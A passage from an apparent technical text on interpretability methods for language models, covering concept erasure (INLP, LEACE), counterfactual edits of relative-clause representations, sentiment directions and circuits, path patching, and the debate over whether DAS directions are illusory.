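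3. Train a new classifier on what is left. It often still beats chance, because several directions carry part of the information.
4. Repeat until new classifiers do no better than chance.
5. Multiply the projections together into one matrix, $P = P_m \cdots P_2P_1$, which erases the feature from any activation.

Each round is a directional ablation along the weights of a probe, and those weights can be a poor choice. In the earlier example $h = (s+f,\,f)$, with sentiment $s$ and formality $f$, the best probe has weights $(1,-1)$. Ablating that direction leaves

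$$\big(f+\tfrac{s}{2},\; f+\tfrac{s}{2}\big),$$

which still contains the sentiment, mixed with formality. A second round finds the direction $(1,1)$ and leaves $(0,0)$. The sentiment is gone, but so is the formality. Ablating the difference between the class means, $(1,0)$, would have left $(0,f)$ after a single round.

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues used INLP to test which features BERT relies on, a method they called amnesic probing. They erased a grammatical feature from the activations, let the rest of the model run as usual, and measured how much worse it predicted words. Because removing any direction may hurt the model's predictions, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

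BERT got 94% of words right before any erasure, but the word is visible in the input in this version of the test, which makes the task easier. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%, which is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech. The evidence for dependency roles, such as subject and object, was much less clear, because erasing them lowered accuracy to 7% and removing random directions lowered it to 12%. INLP removes a direction for each class in each round, so 20 rounds on 41 roles can mean up to 820 directions, more than the activation has entries.

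### Moving a verb across a clause boundary

Erasure can show that a model needs a feature, but not that it uses the feature correctly. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) therefore changes the feature's value instead of removing it. The paper calls this method AlterRep and applies it to relative clauses, such as "that the officers love" in the sentence about the skater. The missing verb lies outside the clause, so it should agree with "skater". If BERT represented the verb as inside the clause, it should be more likely to choose "are", to agree with "officers".

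They ran INLP for eight rounds to get eight perpendicular directions $w_1,\dots,w_8$ that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside. Let $h_N$ be the part of the activation perpendicular to all eight. The two counterfactual activations are

$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{8}|w_j\cdot h|\,w_j, \qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{8}|w_j\cdot h|\,w_j .$$

All eight classifiers place $h^{+}$ inside the clause and $h^{-}$ outside it. With $\alpha = 1$, each projection either keeps its value or changes sign, as in the reflection edit. Ravfogel and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$, so a projection of −0.5 becomes +2 in $h^{+}$ and −2 in $h^{-}$. The edit therefore enlarges the projection even when it leaves the verb on the correct side.

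The training sentences were designed to keep other information out of the eight directions. All the verbs were in the past tense, which in English mostly has the same form in the singular and the plural, so the directions were unlikely to encode grammatical number. The same words also appeared both inside and outside relative clauses. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

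For the test, they hid "is" or "are", edited the activation at that position in one layer, and ran the remaining layers. They measured the share of probability that went to the wrong form,

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{P(\text{wrong form})}{P(\text{wrong form})+P(\text{right form})} .$$

Where the two nouns differed in number, BERT's error rate was about 8% before the edit. Moving the verb inside the clause raised it by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7. Moving the verb further outside lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars overlapped. Because this left little room for improvement, a further test used only sentences that BERT had originally got wrong. There, the same edit lowered the error rate by up to 16 points. Some of that gain may have come from disturbance alone, since almost any change tends to help on sentences selected for being wrong.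 The reported random comparison covers the full set of sentences, so it does not rule this out.

The controls support the main result. Moving the verb's representation made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Editing ten random eight-dimensional subspaces produced only very small changes, which did not follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also worked on other kinds, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent these clauses partly as a single category.

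Only edits in layers 5 to 8 had the predicted effects, although probes detected the clause boundary with over 90% accuracy in every layer after the embeddings. BERT-large, which has 24 layers, showed the same pattern in layers 12 to 17. In smaller models, random edits did more damage, and in the two-layer BERT-tiny, the relative-clause edit did no better than random ones.

A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that later layers are nonlinear and may transform the edited activation in ways that a linear method can't account for. There are also simpler possible explanations. An edit in layer 2 changes the activation only at the verb's position, so later layers may copy the correct boundary information back from other words. By layer 10, BERT may already have determined the verb's number. Even the successful edits left most of the probability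 on the correct form, so either they changed the feature only partly or BERT also uses other cues to agreement. Making the edits stronger doesn't solve this, because at $\alpha = 8$ errors began to rise in the control sentences too.

### Erasing with the smallest change

INLP needs many rounds because it removes whatever the latest classifier finds. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation, so an eraser has to make the class means equal. The "if" part is easy to see, because a linear classifier's average score on a class equals its score on the class mean, so equal means give every class the same average score.

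Many edits make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}W\,(h-\bar h).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation. The matrix $W$ whitens the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. $\Sigma_{hz}$ is the covariance between activations and class labels, and $P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}$ projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations vary with the labels. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and subtracting the result removes the feature.

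For a concept with two classes, the formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\bar h)}{w\cdot\Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu ,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ the covariance of all the activations. The vector $w$ points the same way as the Fisher discriminant. LEACE thus measures the concept along the direction that separates the classes best and removes it along the mean difference. In the sentiment example, if both quantities average zero, it subtracts $(s,0)$ and leaves $(f,f)$, with the formality untouched in both entries.

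The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only data distributed like the sample used to compute the means and covariances. BERT's later layers are nonlinear, so they might still recover an erased feature.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to repeat amnesic probing on BERT-base, erasing 18 parts of speech from one layer at a time. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8, and its largest effect was at layer 11. They conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, although previous studies had found that part-of-speech probes worked best at earlier layers.

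The LEACE result is more credible than the INLP result. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 of the 768 over 20 rounds and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common label. If LEACE erases part of speech at layer 4, later layers can recompute it from the surrounding words, but at layer 11 almost no layers remain to do so. The peak at layer 11 therefore doesn't show that BERT only starts using part of speech there.

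Erasing the feature from every layer in turn prevents this recovery. Belrose and colleagues call this procedure concept scrubbing, and fit each layer's eraser on activations that the earlier erasers have changed. They applied it to LLaMA and Pythia, two families of models that predict the next word. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, scrubbing raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. They take this as strong evidence that such models rely heavily on part of speech.

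At least in Pythia, the removal of part-of-speech information can't explain all of the increase in loss. Scrubbing raised the 12-billion-parameter model's loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, while guessing words purely by their frequency gives 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still do at least that well, so scrubbing probably also pushed the activations off-distribution. SAL, an older eraser, raised the loss to 4.69, so the concept's apparent importance depends a lot on the eraser.

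### Repeating the test with cleaner erasers

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared INLP and LEACE with mean projection, which ablates in one step the differences between each class's mean and the mean of the remaining classes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had found that mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less. Most of INLP's side effects appeared only after it had already hidden gender.

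The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy, in percent, after erasure. The figures in brackets are the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead. Without any edit, accuracy was 94.1%.

| Method | Dependency roles (41) | Fine parts of speech (45) | Coarse parts of speech (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
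| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than erasing the feature in two of the three cases. One of these, fine parts of speech, reverses the finding of Elazar and colleagues, who reported 12% after erasure and 56% after random removal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to INLP's random initialization, which affects how many rounds it needs. Erasure with mean projection or LEACE has an effect for all three features, but a far smaller one than the INLP results suggested.

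They also added the correct labels back to the erased activations. If erasure had removed only the feature, this should restore the predictions. For dependency roles, accuracy reached 97% with mean projection or LEACE but 87% with INLP, so INLP had evidently removed other information that the labels couldn't replace.

The effect of erasing coarse parts of speech also varied widely by word type. With mean projection, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners such as "the" but did not fall on verbs. The sample of words in this breakdown appears to be small, and the main results come from a single run. One weakness of the random comparison, both here and in Belrose and colleagues, is that a few random directions in a 768-dimensional space usually carry little of the variation between texts, while directions that separate nouns from verbs may carry a lot. Removing random directions with the same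 total variance would be a fairer test.

### What erasure leaves behind

Checking an eraser with a new probe brings back the original problem, since the probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, illustrate this with a toy language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "goes" only in the singular. Even after a perfect eraser removes grammatical number, a probe can still predict it from the identity of the verb. To prevent this, the eraser would have to remove the verb's identity as well.

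Their solution is to split each activation into a concept part $h_\parallel$ and a remainder $h_\perp$, and then combine remainders with concept parts drawn at random from other texts. This is directional patching with many random donors. It breaks the correlation between the two parts, so they can measure how much the remainder alone determines whether the model chooses a singular or a plural verb:

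$$\text{erasure ratio} = 1 - \frac{I_q(C;\,h_\perp)}{I(C;\,h)} .$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. $C$ is the concept's value in the model's next word, and $q$ marks the shuffled combinations. A ratio of 1 means the remainder has no influence on the concept.

Guerner and colleagues tested LEACE on GPT-2 and Llama 2, using three concepts: verb number, French gender and opinions in restaurant reviews. On average, LEACE erased 64% of the information about a concept. It erased 78% and 76% for English verb number in the two models, but only 57% for French gender. They can't tell whether the rest survived because correlated features led LEACE to choose a slightly wrong direction, or because the models encode part of the concept nonlinearly.

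The direction could still be used to control the verb. Replacing the concept part with one from a text of the chosen number made both models prefer the chosen form almost as often as they had originally preferred the correct one. The same intervention failed for French gender. Changing a concept along a direction can therefore work even if ablating that direction leaves much of the concept in place, so a behaviour that survives ablation may still depend on the concept.

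All the BERT experiments edit the whole activation at a layer, so they can trace a feature to a layer but not to a head or an MLP. When an AlterRep edit at layer 7 changes the verb, the boundary information it reverses could have come from any of the 84 attention heads and 7 MLPs in the first seven layers. Any of the 60 heads and 5 MLPs in the remaining layers could have used that information to choose between "is" and "are".

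## Sentiment in film reviews: from a word list to attention heads

In 2023, Tigges and colleagues used a learned direction and matched prompts to trace how a model keeps track of whether a film review is favourable, down to individual attention heads. Their main prompts follow the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"), so the model should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". To avoid depending on a single word, they averaged the logit difference over five positive and five negative answers.

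They used GPT-2 small and two larger models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. For each task they chose the smallest model that could do it.

### A direction from 55 adjectives

Tigges and colleagues used five methods to estimate the sentiment direction from the residual stream at the adjective. They trained on 55 adjectives and kept 30 others, and all the verbs, for testing. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, difference in means and logistic regression gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The least similar pair was DAS and two-means clustering, at 0.73, an angle of about 43 degrees. Random directions had a similarity of about 0.02 or less with any of the five. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the methods give noisy versions of one direction.

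The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks. With 55 examples in 768 dimensions, a logistic regression that penalises large weights tends to stay close to the difference in means whatever the model represents. An adjective's activation in the first layer is also little more than the word's embedding, so a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant words there may not reflect how they are used in a sentence.

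Negation is a good test of the sentiment direction, because "doubt" is a negative word but "Don't doubt it" is reassuring. One experiment used 27 such examples and compared the projection onto this direction at the negated word in layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small. With the difference-in-means direction, the projection moved to the other side of the average between the two layers in 89% of cases, and with the other estimators the rate was between 78% and 100%. By layer 10, the direction therefore tracks the sentiment of the phrase and not just the word.

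They also projected ordinary web text onto the first-layer directions and used GPT-4 to label the words with the most extreme projections as positive, neutral or negative. The labels matched the direction for 78–89% of these words, though people gave the labels only a quick check.

### Template prompts and real reviews

To test whether the model uses the direction, they ran directional patching in Pythia-1.4b, first on templates with new adjectives and then on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews that people labelled phrase by phrase. The model had to answer "Positive" or "Negative" after each phrase. They kept the phrases that it classified correctly and formed 460 pairs, each made of two phrases of equal length.

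The two phrases in such a pair may share almost no words, which would spoil ordinary patching but matters less when the intervention changes only the projection on one direction.

In the table, a shift of 100% means that the patch moved the logit difference as far as switching to the other prompt would. Each figure comes from that method's best layer, so all of them somewhat overstate how well the methods work.

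| Direction | Templates: shift | Templates: answers flipped | Real reviews: shift | Real reviews: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Two-means clustering | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

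On real reviews, DAS flipped three times as many answers as difference in means, but this ratio exaggerates the gap between the methods. An answer flips only when the logit difference crosses zero, which takes a shift of about 50% if the two prompts start equally far from zero. DAS's average shift of 47% flipped about half the pairs, while difference in means averaged 27.5%, too little to flip most of them. The average shift was about 1.7 times as large with DAS.

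DAS still outperforms the other methods on real reviews, a gap that was mostly hidden on the templates. DAS may have come closer to the direction the model uses, while the other methods pick up whatever distinguishes the two lists of adjectives, which may include more than sentiment. DAS trained on the same simple templates, so if it had merely overfitted to them, it should have lost its lead on real reviews. Overfitting did appear when Tigges and colleagues let DAS use more dimensions, and the share of flipped answers fell to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three.

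The other explanation is that the DAS direction changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use, which is a known risk of the method. Success on real reviews doesn't rule this out, because both tasks end in a choice between a favourable and an unfavourable word. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that DAS may overfit or push activations off-distribution, and they included logistic regression as a sanity check. The lower figures are therefore the safer estimate of how much sentiment the direction carries. Even DAS left nearly half the answers unchanged, so a single direction at a single layer doesn't capture the model's whole representation of sentiment.

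Directions from near the middle of the model transferred best to real reviews. This fits Fabien's view that directions which work there are more likely to represent something abstract.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching measures all the effects of a head's output. If an early head reads the adjective and a later head copies the result, patching either one damages the answer but doesn't show that the later head depends on the earlier one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching to separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

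Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, illustrate the idea with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream:

$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big).$$

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each occurrence its own label makes it possible to change them separately:

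$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big).$$

Ordinary patching of $f_0$ sets both $x_1$ and $x_3$ to the second prompt. Changing only $x_1$ measures the direct effect of $f_0$ on the output, and changing only $x_3$ measures its effect through $f_1$. Since $f_1$ is usually nonlinear, the two effects may not add up to the total effect.

In a transformer, researchers use path patching to work backwards from the answer.

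1. Run the original prompt and the second prompt, and store the output of every head.
2. Rerun the original prompt with one head's output replaced by its value on the second prompt. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs, so that the change can reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLPs.
3. Repeat this for every head, keep those with a large effect, and look at which words they attend to.
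4. Treat these heads as receivers. For each earlier head, replace its output only as it enters the receivers' queries, keys or values, then let the layers after the receivers run normally.
5. Continue until the trail reaches the words of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues applied this procedure to GPT-2 small on the names task, in which the model completes a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. They found a circuit (a set of connected components that accounts for most of a behaviour) with 26 attention heads. Its last stage includes three heads that copy the name they attend to. Two others, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head, counting from zero), make the name they attend to less likely.

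An account that fits the attention patterns may still explain little of the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated text, in a small two-layer model. On their scale, 0% means no better than treating these heads as irrelevant, and 100% means reproducing the model's loss on every example. The paths in the standard account scored only 28%. Adding more paths from the same words, through other heads in the first layer, raised the score to 49%. They also stress that such a result holds only for the texts tested, since a component may behave quite differently on others.

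### Nine heads in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues applied path patching to the film template, pairing each prompt with a version whose sentiment was flipped. Patching the direct path to the output reduced the logit difference by at least 5% for each of four heads. Two of these, 8.5 and 9.2, attended to the second "movie" in the prompt, a word with no sentiment of its own. Patching paths into these two heads identified two earlier heads that write to that position. Lower thresholds added three more heads, bringing the circuit to nine.

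| Heads | Position where they write | Words they attend to | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | Second "movie" | Adjective and verb | Collect the review's sentiment |
| 8.5, 9.10 | Final "is" | Second "movie" | Pass on the collected sentiment |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | Final "is" | Adjective and verb | Read the sentiment directly |
| 9.2 | Final "is" | Adjective, verb and second "movie" | Do both |

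The route through "movie" has a small effect. Patching the paths from heads 7.1 and 7.5 into heads 8.5 and 9.2 shifted the logit difference by only 7% and 4%. In such a short prompt, the heads at the end can easily attend directly to the adjective and the verb.

To test whether the heads use the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues patched the circuit at the adjective and the verb. Patching the full activations flipped 97% of answers and reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% and reduced the logit difference by 54.8%. The direction therefore accounts for about 73% of the effect on the logit difference, and the circuit carries other information as well.

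Some of that other information may be the words themselves. All ten answer words, including "great" and "terrible", are also training adjectives. A head that merely copies the adjective would help the model answer some prompts correctly, and an edit along the sentiment direction would not remove all of that help. Excluding these adjectives from the prompts would separate copying from sentiment.

The search covered attention heads and mostly left out the MLPs. Some MLP neurons write strongly along the sentiment direction, and a few of these respond to negation. One neuron in layer 3 is active on "hesitate" in "I would not hesitate". Its activation depends partly on head 1.0, which attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not". The film template contains no negation, so a circuit found with it can't include this mechanism.

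### Sentiment stored at commas

Collecting sentiment at "movie" is an example of what Tigges and colleagues call the summarisation motif, in which the model gathers sentiment at a neutral word or punctuation mark and later heads read it from there. They studied the motif further in Pythia-2.8b with short stories about two people. In one, Carl hates parties, Jack loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ends "Jack feels very", and they compared the model's predictions of "excited" and "nervous" as the next word.

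Several important heads attended mainly to the comma after "Jack loves parties" and less to the words before it. To measure how much the commas matter, the researchers patched in the values that heads read from a story with the preferences reversed. They froze the attention weights because otherwise the model could stop attending to the patched commas. Replacing the values at the whole phrase reduced the logit difference by 75%. Replacing them only at the words reduced it by 38%, and only at the commas by 37%, so the commas carried about half of the effect.

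The share grew with distance. In a similar test, patching the full stops that end each preference sentence had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. The ratio rose to 1.15 after Tigges and colleagues inserted 22 irrelevant tokens. They suggest that summaries may matter more in long texts, although a test of one template in one model is weak evidence for that.

The comma result also holds on real reviews. Tigges and colleagues had Pythia-2.8b classify sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and kept the correctly classified ones that contained at least one comma. Accuracy on these sentences therefore started at 100%, while guessing would give 50%.

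| Ablation | Accuracy | Above-chance accuracy lost | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 62% | 76% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% | 36% | 18% |
| Whole activation at commas, replaced by the average comma | 81% | 38% | 17% |

Both headline figures, 76% and 36%, are shares of the 50 points of accuracy above chance. The abstract's wording for the comma effect, "nearly half of which (36%)", makes it easy to mistake the 36% for a share of the 76%. Ablation at all tokens lowered accuracy by 38 points and ablation at commas lowered it by 18, so the comma effect is 47% of the total. Measured by logit difference, it is only about a quarter (18 out of 71). The claim that nearly half of the sentiment passes through commas therefore holds only when the effect is measured by how many answers changed, not by how far the preference moved.

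Replacing the whole comma activation did barely more damage than ablating the single direction, so most of the information the model uses from commas for this task seems to lie along that direction. Ablating a small set of random directions changed the results by less than 1%. The direction came from DAS, so the doubt about how DAS directions act also applies to this result.

### One axis or two

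Tigges and colleagues asked whether they had found a single axis from negative to positive or just the difference between two separate directions. They argue that the question has no definite answer. They also found a direction $x$ for emotionally charged words in general. With $y$ as the sentiment direction, one can write

$$p = x + y, \qquad n = x - y,$$

and call $p$ the direction for positive words and $n$ the one for negative words. Either pair of directions describes the same plane.

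Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, makes the stronger claim that models process good and bad news at different depths. The experiments used three small chat models and 100 neutral prompts, such as one about receiving an email from a PhD programme. Each prompt also had a good-news and a bad-news version. In this example, the programme accepts or rejects the writer. Venkatesh patched activations from each version into the run on the neutral prompt. The effect of good news peaked 53–66% of the way through the model, and that of bad news at 14–27%.

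These peaks may not reveal two processes, for several reasons. Most of the "negative" words in the output measure are neutral, such as "okay", "noted" and "received", so it partly measures the absence of congratulation. Venkatesh matched the prompts' lengths by padding the start, which lines up their ends but not their words, so "accepted" may replace "an". The peak is also defined as the layer with the maximum change in score, which could mean the largest signed change. In that case, because bad news should lower the score, the peak would be a layer where the bad news had little effect or raised the score.

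The steering results fit a single axis better. Adding the good-news direction made next-word predictions more positive on 92–100% of neutral prompts, depending on the model, and subtracting it made them more negative on 70–84%. The bad-news direction from the early layers had little effect in two models and the opposite of the expected effect in the third. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" may be easier to recognise than good news. That would explain an early peak without a separate process for negative sentiment.

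Another problem is that a contrast between positive and negative labels mixes pleasantness with arousal, the difference between calm and intense feeling, as *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) points out. This probably affects the vector in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), a difference in means between passages about contentment, flow, relief and serenity and passages about distress, frustration, weariness and dread. Most of the positive states are calm and most of the negative ones aren't, so adding the vector may make a model calmer as well as more positive. The film adjectives are less lopsided, because the positive and negative sets each include both intense words ("spectacular", "horrific") and milder ones ("pleasant", "dull").

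### Rewriting a review

In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026) gave GPT-2 prompts that require it to reverse the sentiment, such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", where the next word should be "bad". They looked for attention heads that pushed the output towards "bad" or "good". To trace how components affect one another, they used transcoders, which approximate an MLP with a large set of more interpretable features.

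Three of the five heads they single out are also among the nine in the film-review circuit. Five heads chosen at random from GPT-2's 144 would include 0.3 of those nine on average. Heads 10.1 and 10.4 attend to "good" and make the model more likely to repeat it, which is harmful in this task. This fits well with their behaviour in the film template, where they read the adjective and favour an answer with the same sentiment.

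The third shared head, 7.5, may have the same function in both tasks, moving sentiment from a word that expresses it to a later word that doesn't. In the film template, it carries sentiment from the adjective and the verb to "movie". In the rewriting task, it carries information from the label "Negative" to the last word, where the MLPs in layers 8 and 9 use it to favour "bad".

Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied the value that head 7.5 reads from the label by factors of up to 1,024. This raised the share of sentences from real reviews that GPT-2 successfully reversed, from under 50% to over 90%, while the amount of rewriting changed by less than 10%. This is good evidence that the head matters, although such large factors may well push activations off-distribution. Amplifying head 7.5 while reversing head 10.1 worked no better than amplifying 7.5 alone.

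The shared heads may be specific to a narrow kind of sentence, because both sets of prompts end in "This movie is". Some may also have little to do with sentiment. Head 10.7, another of the five, attends to "good" and pushes the answer away from it. Wang and colleagues had found the same head pushing answers away from people's names, so it may suppress repetition of many kinds of word. Restricting the edits to a sentiment direction would have helped to distinguish a head that carries sentiment from one that only copies or suppresses words, but Nguyen and colleagues did not do this.

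## A direction that works through the wrong pathway

DAS may have changed the most answers about film reviews because it found a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that DAS can find such a pathway in GPT-2 small on the names task. Researchers usually call this task indirect object identification because the missing name in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave".

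### A part with more effect than the whole

In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for this task, four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes little.

The signal has only two values, so a single direction could carry it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for such a direction at the last token, both in the residual stream after layer 8 and in the hidden activation of the layer-8 MLP. An MLP in GPT-2 small expands its input into 3,072 hidden values and applies a nonlinear function to each. The matrix $W_{out}$ then turns the results into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

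They patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store" and "Then, John and Mary went to the store", both followed by "John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary" for both, but a model with the wrong position signal should copy "John". The test prompts used different names, objects and sentence templates from the training prompts.

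| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Whole hidden activation of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

On this scale, a drop of 100% means the model has no preference on average, and a larger drop means it prefers the wrong name. Patching the MLP direction nearly halved the preference for the right name but changed few answers. Patching the whole hidden activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference.

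### Dormant and disconnected directions

An example with two coordinates shows how intervening on part of an activation can have more effect than intervening on all of it. Suppose the first coordinate depends on the order of the names, but no later part of the model uses it. The second coordinate affects the answer but is zero on every natural prompt. The natural activations are then $(1,0)$ for one order and $(-1,0)$ for the other.

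Now patch the first activation from the second along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The projections on $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, so the result is

$$(1,0) + \Big(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big)\,\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (1,0)-(1,1) = (0,-1).$$

The two prompts differ only in the first coordinate, but the patch turns part of that difference into a change in the second, which changes the answer. Patching the whole activation instead gives $(-1,0)$. The second coordinate is still zero, so the answer stays the same.

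Makelov and colleagues call a direction disconnected if changing an activation's projection on it never changes the output. They call a direction dormant if some values of the projection would change the output, but swapping its value between natural inputs makes almost no difference. Patching along either direction alone has little or no effect, because the output doesn't depend on the disconnected direction and projections on the dormant direction barely differ between prompts.

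If $v$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with the disconnected direction, the change along the dormant direction is proportional to $\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. DAS maximizes the effect, so it should mix the two directions equally. The MLP direction in GPT-2 fits this prediction fairly well. $W_{out}$ maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so its null space, which it maps to zero, has at least 2,304 dimensions. The learned direction's component in the null space had length 0.65, and its component in the row space had length 0.75. Patching along the null-space component alone necessarily had no effect. Patching along the row-space component alone lowered the logit difference by only 13.5%, so most of the original 46.7% reduction depended on variation that $W_{out}$ maps to zero.

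Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal even if it doesn't use it, so some of its hidden values will vary with the signal. $W_{out}$ can also write in any direction of the stream, including the one the later heads read.

To test this, they ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of the usual size. They kept the real MLP in place and added to its output only the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect than the one in the trained MLP. This is the best evidence in the paper. Random weights can't have learned anything about the order of names, so the patch worked because of where the MLP was in the network.

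### Changing facts

The second set of experiments used GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP so that patching along it would replace one fact's answer with the other's. For example, patching from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" was meant to change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". This often worked, but the effect disappeared when they patched only the row-space part of the direction, and patching the whole hidden activation hardly changed the preference between the two cities.

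These patches are closely related to ROME, a method that edits facts in a model by adding a rank-one matrix, $ab^{\top}$, to $W_{out}$. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every patch along one MLP direction there is a rank-one edit with the same effect on the MLP's output at that token. Conversely, in layers 20 to 35 they could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. After they removed the null-space part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect, with every score falling below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model becomes certain of the new answer.

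This may explain why ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues (2023) found. The edit can create a pathway through a layer that had no role in recalling the fact, so being able to change a fact by editing a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

### Checking a learned direction

Makelov and colleagues use several tests for an MLP direction:

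- Patch the whole component. If the direction has a large effect and the whole component has none, something is wrong.
- Remove the null-space part of the direction, rescale the rest to length 1 and patch along that. A direction that the model really uses should keep most of its effect.
- Compare how well the two parts separate natural activations. In GPT-2, the null-space part separated the two name orders much better than the row-space part did.
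- Repeat the search with random weights in the MLP.

Using more dimensions doesn't avoid the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%, but splitting its directions into null-space and row-space parts and patching both lowered it by only 17%.

The direction in the residual stream passed comparable tests. Later components together read every dimension of the stream, so the stream has no null space in the same sense. Makelov and colleagues instead kept only the part of the direction that the three main copying heads can read through their queries, and the logit difference still dropped by 127.5%. The full direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that shifts those heads' attention fastest from one name to the other. Among all heads and MLPs, only the four heads in layers 7 and 8 wrote different amounts along the full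 direction for the two name orders.

They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because everything that components write at a token position has to pass through it. Tigges and colleagues did so for sentiment, which makes this particular problem less likely in their results. But most of the checks on the residual-stream direction relied on a circuit that other researchers had already worked out, so someone using DAS to find an unknown circuit can't run those checks.

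### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS. They argue first that the row-space test can fail a perfectly good direction. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, with hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and output

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x .$$

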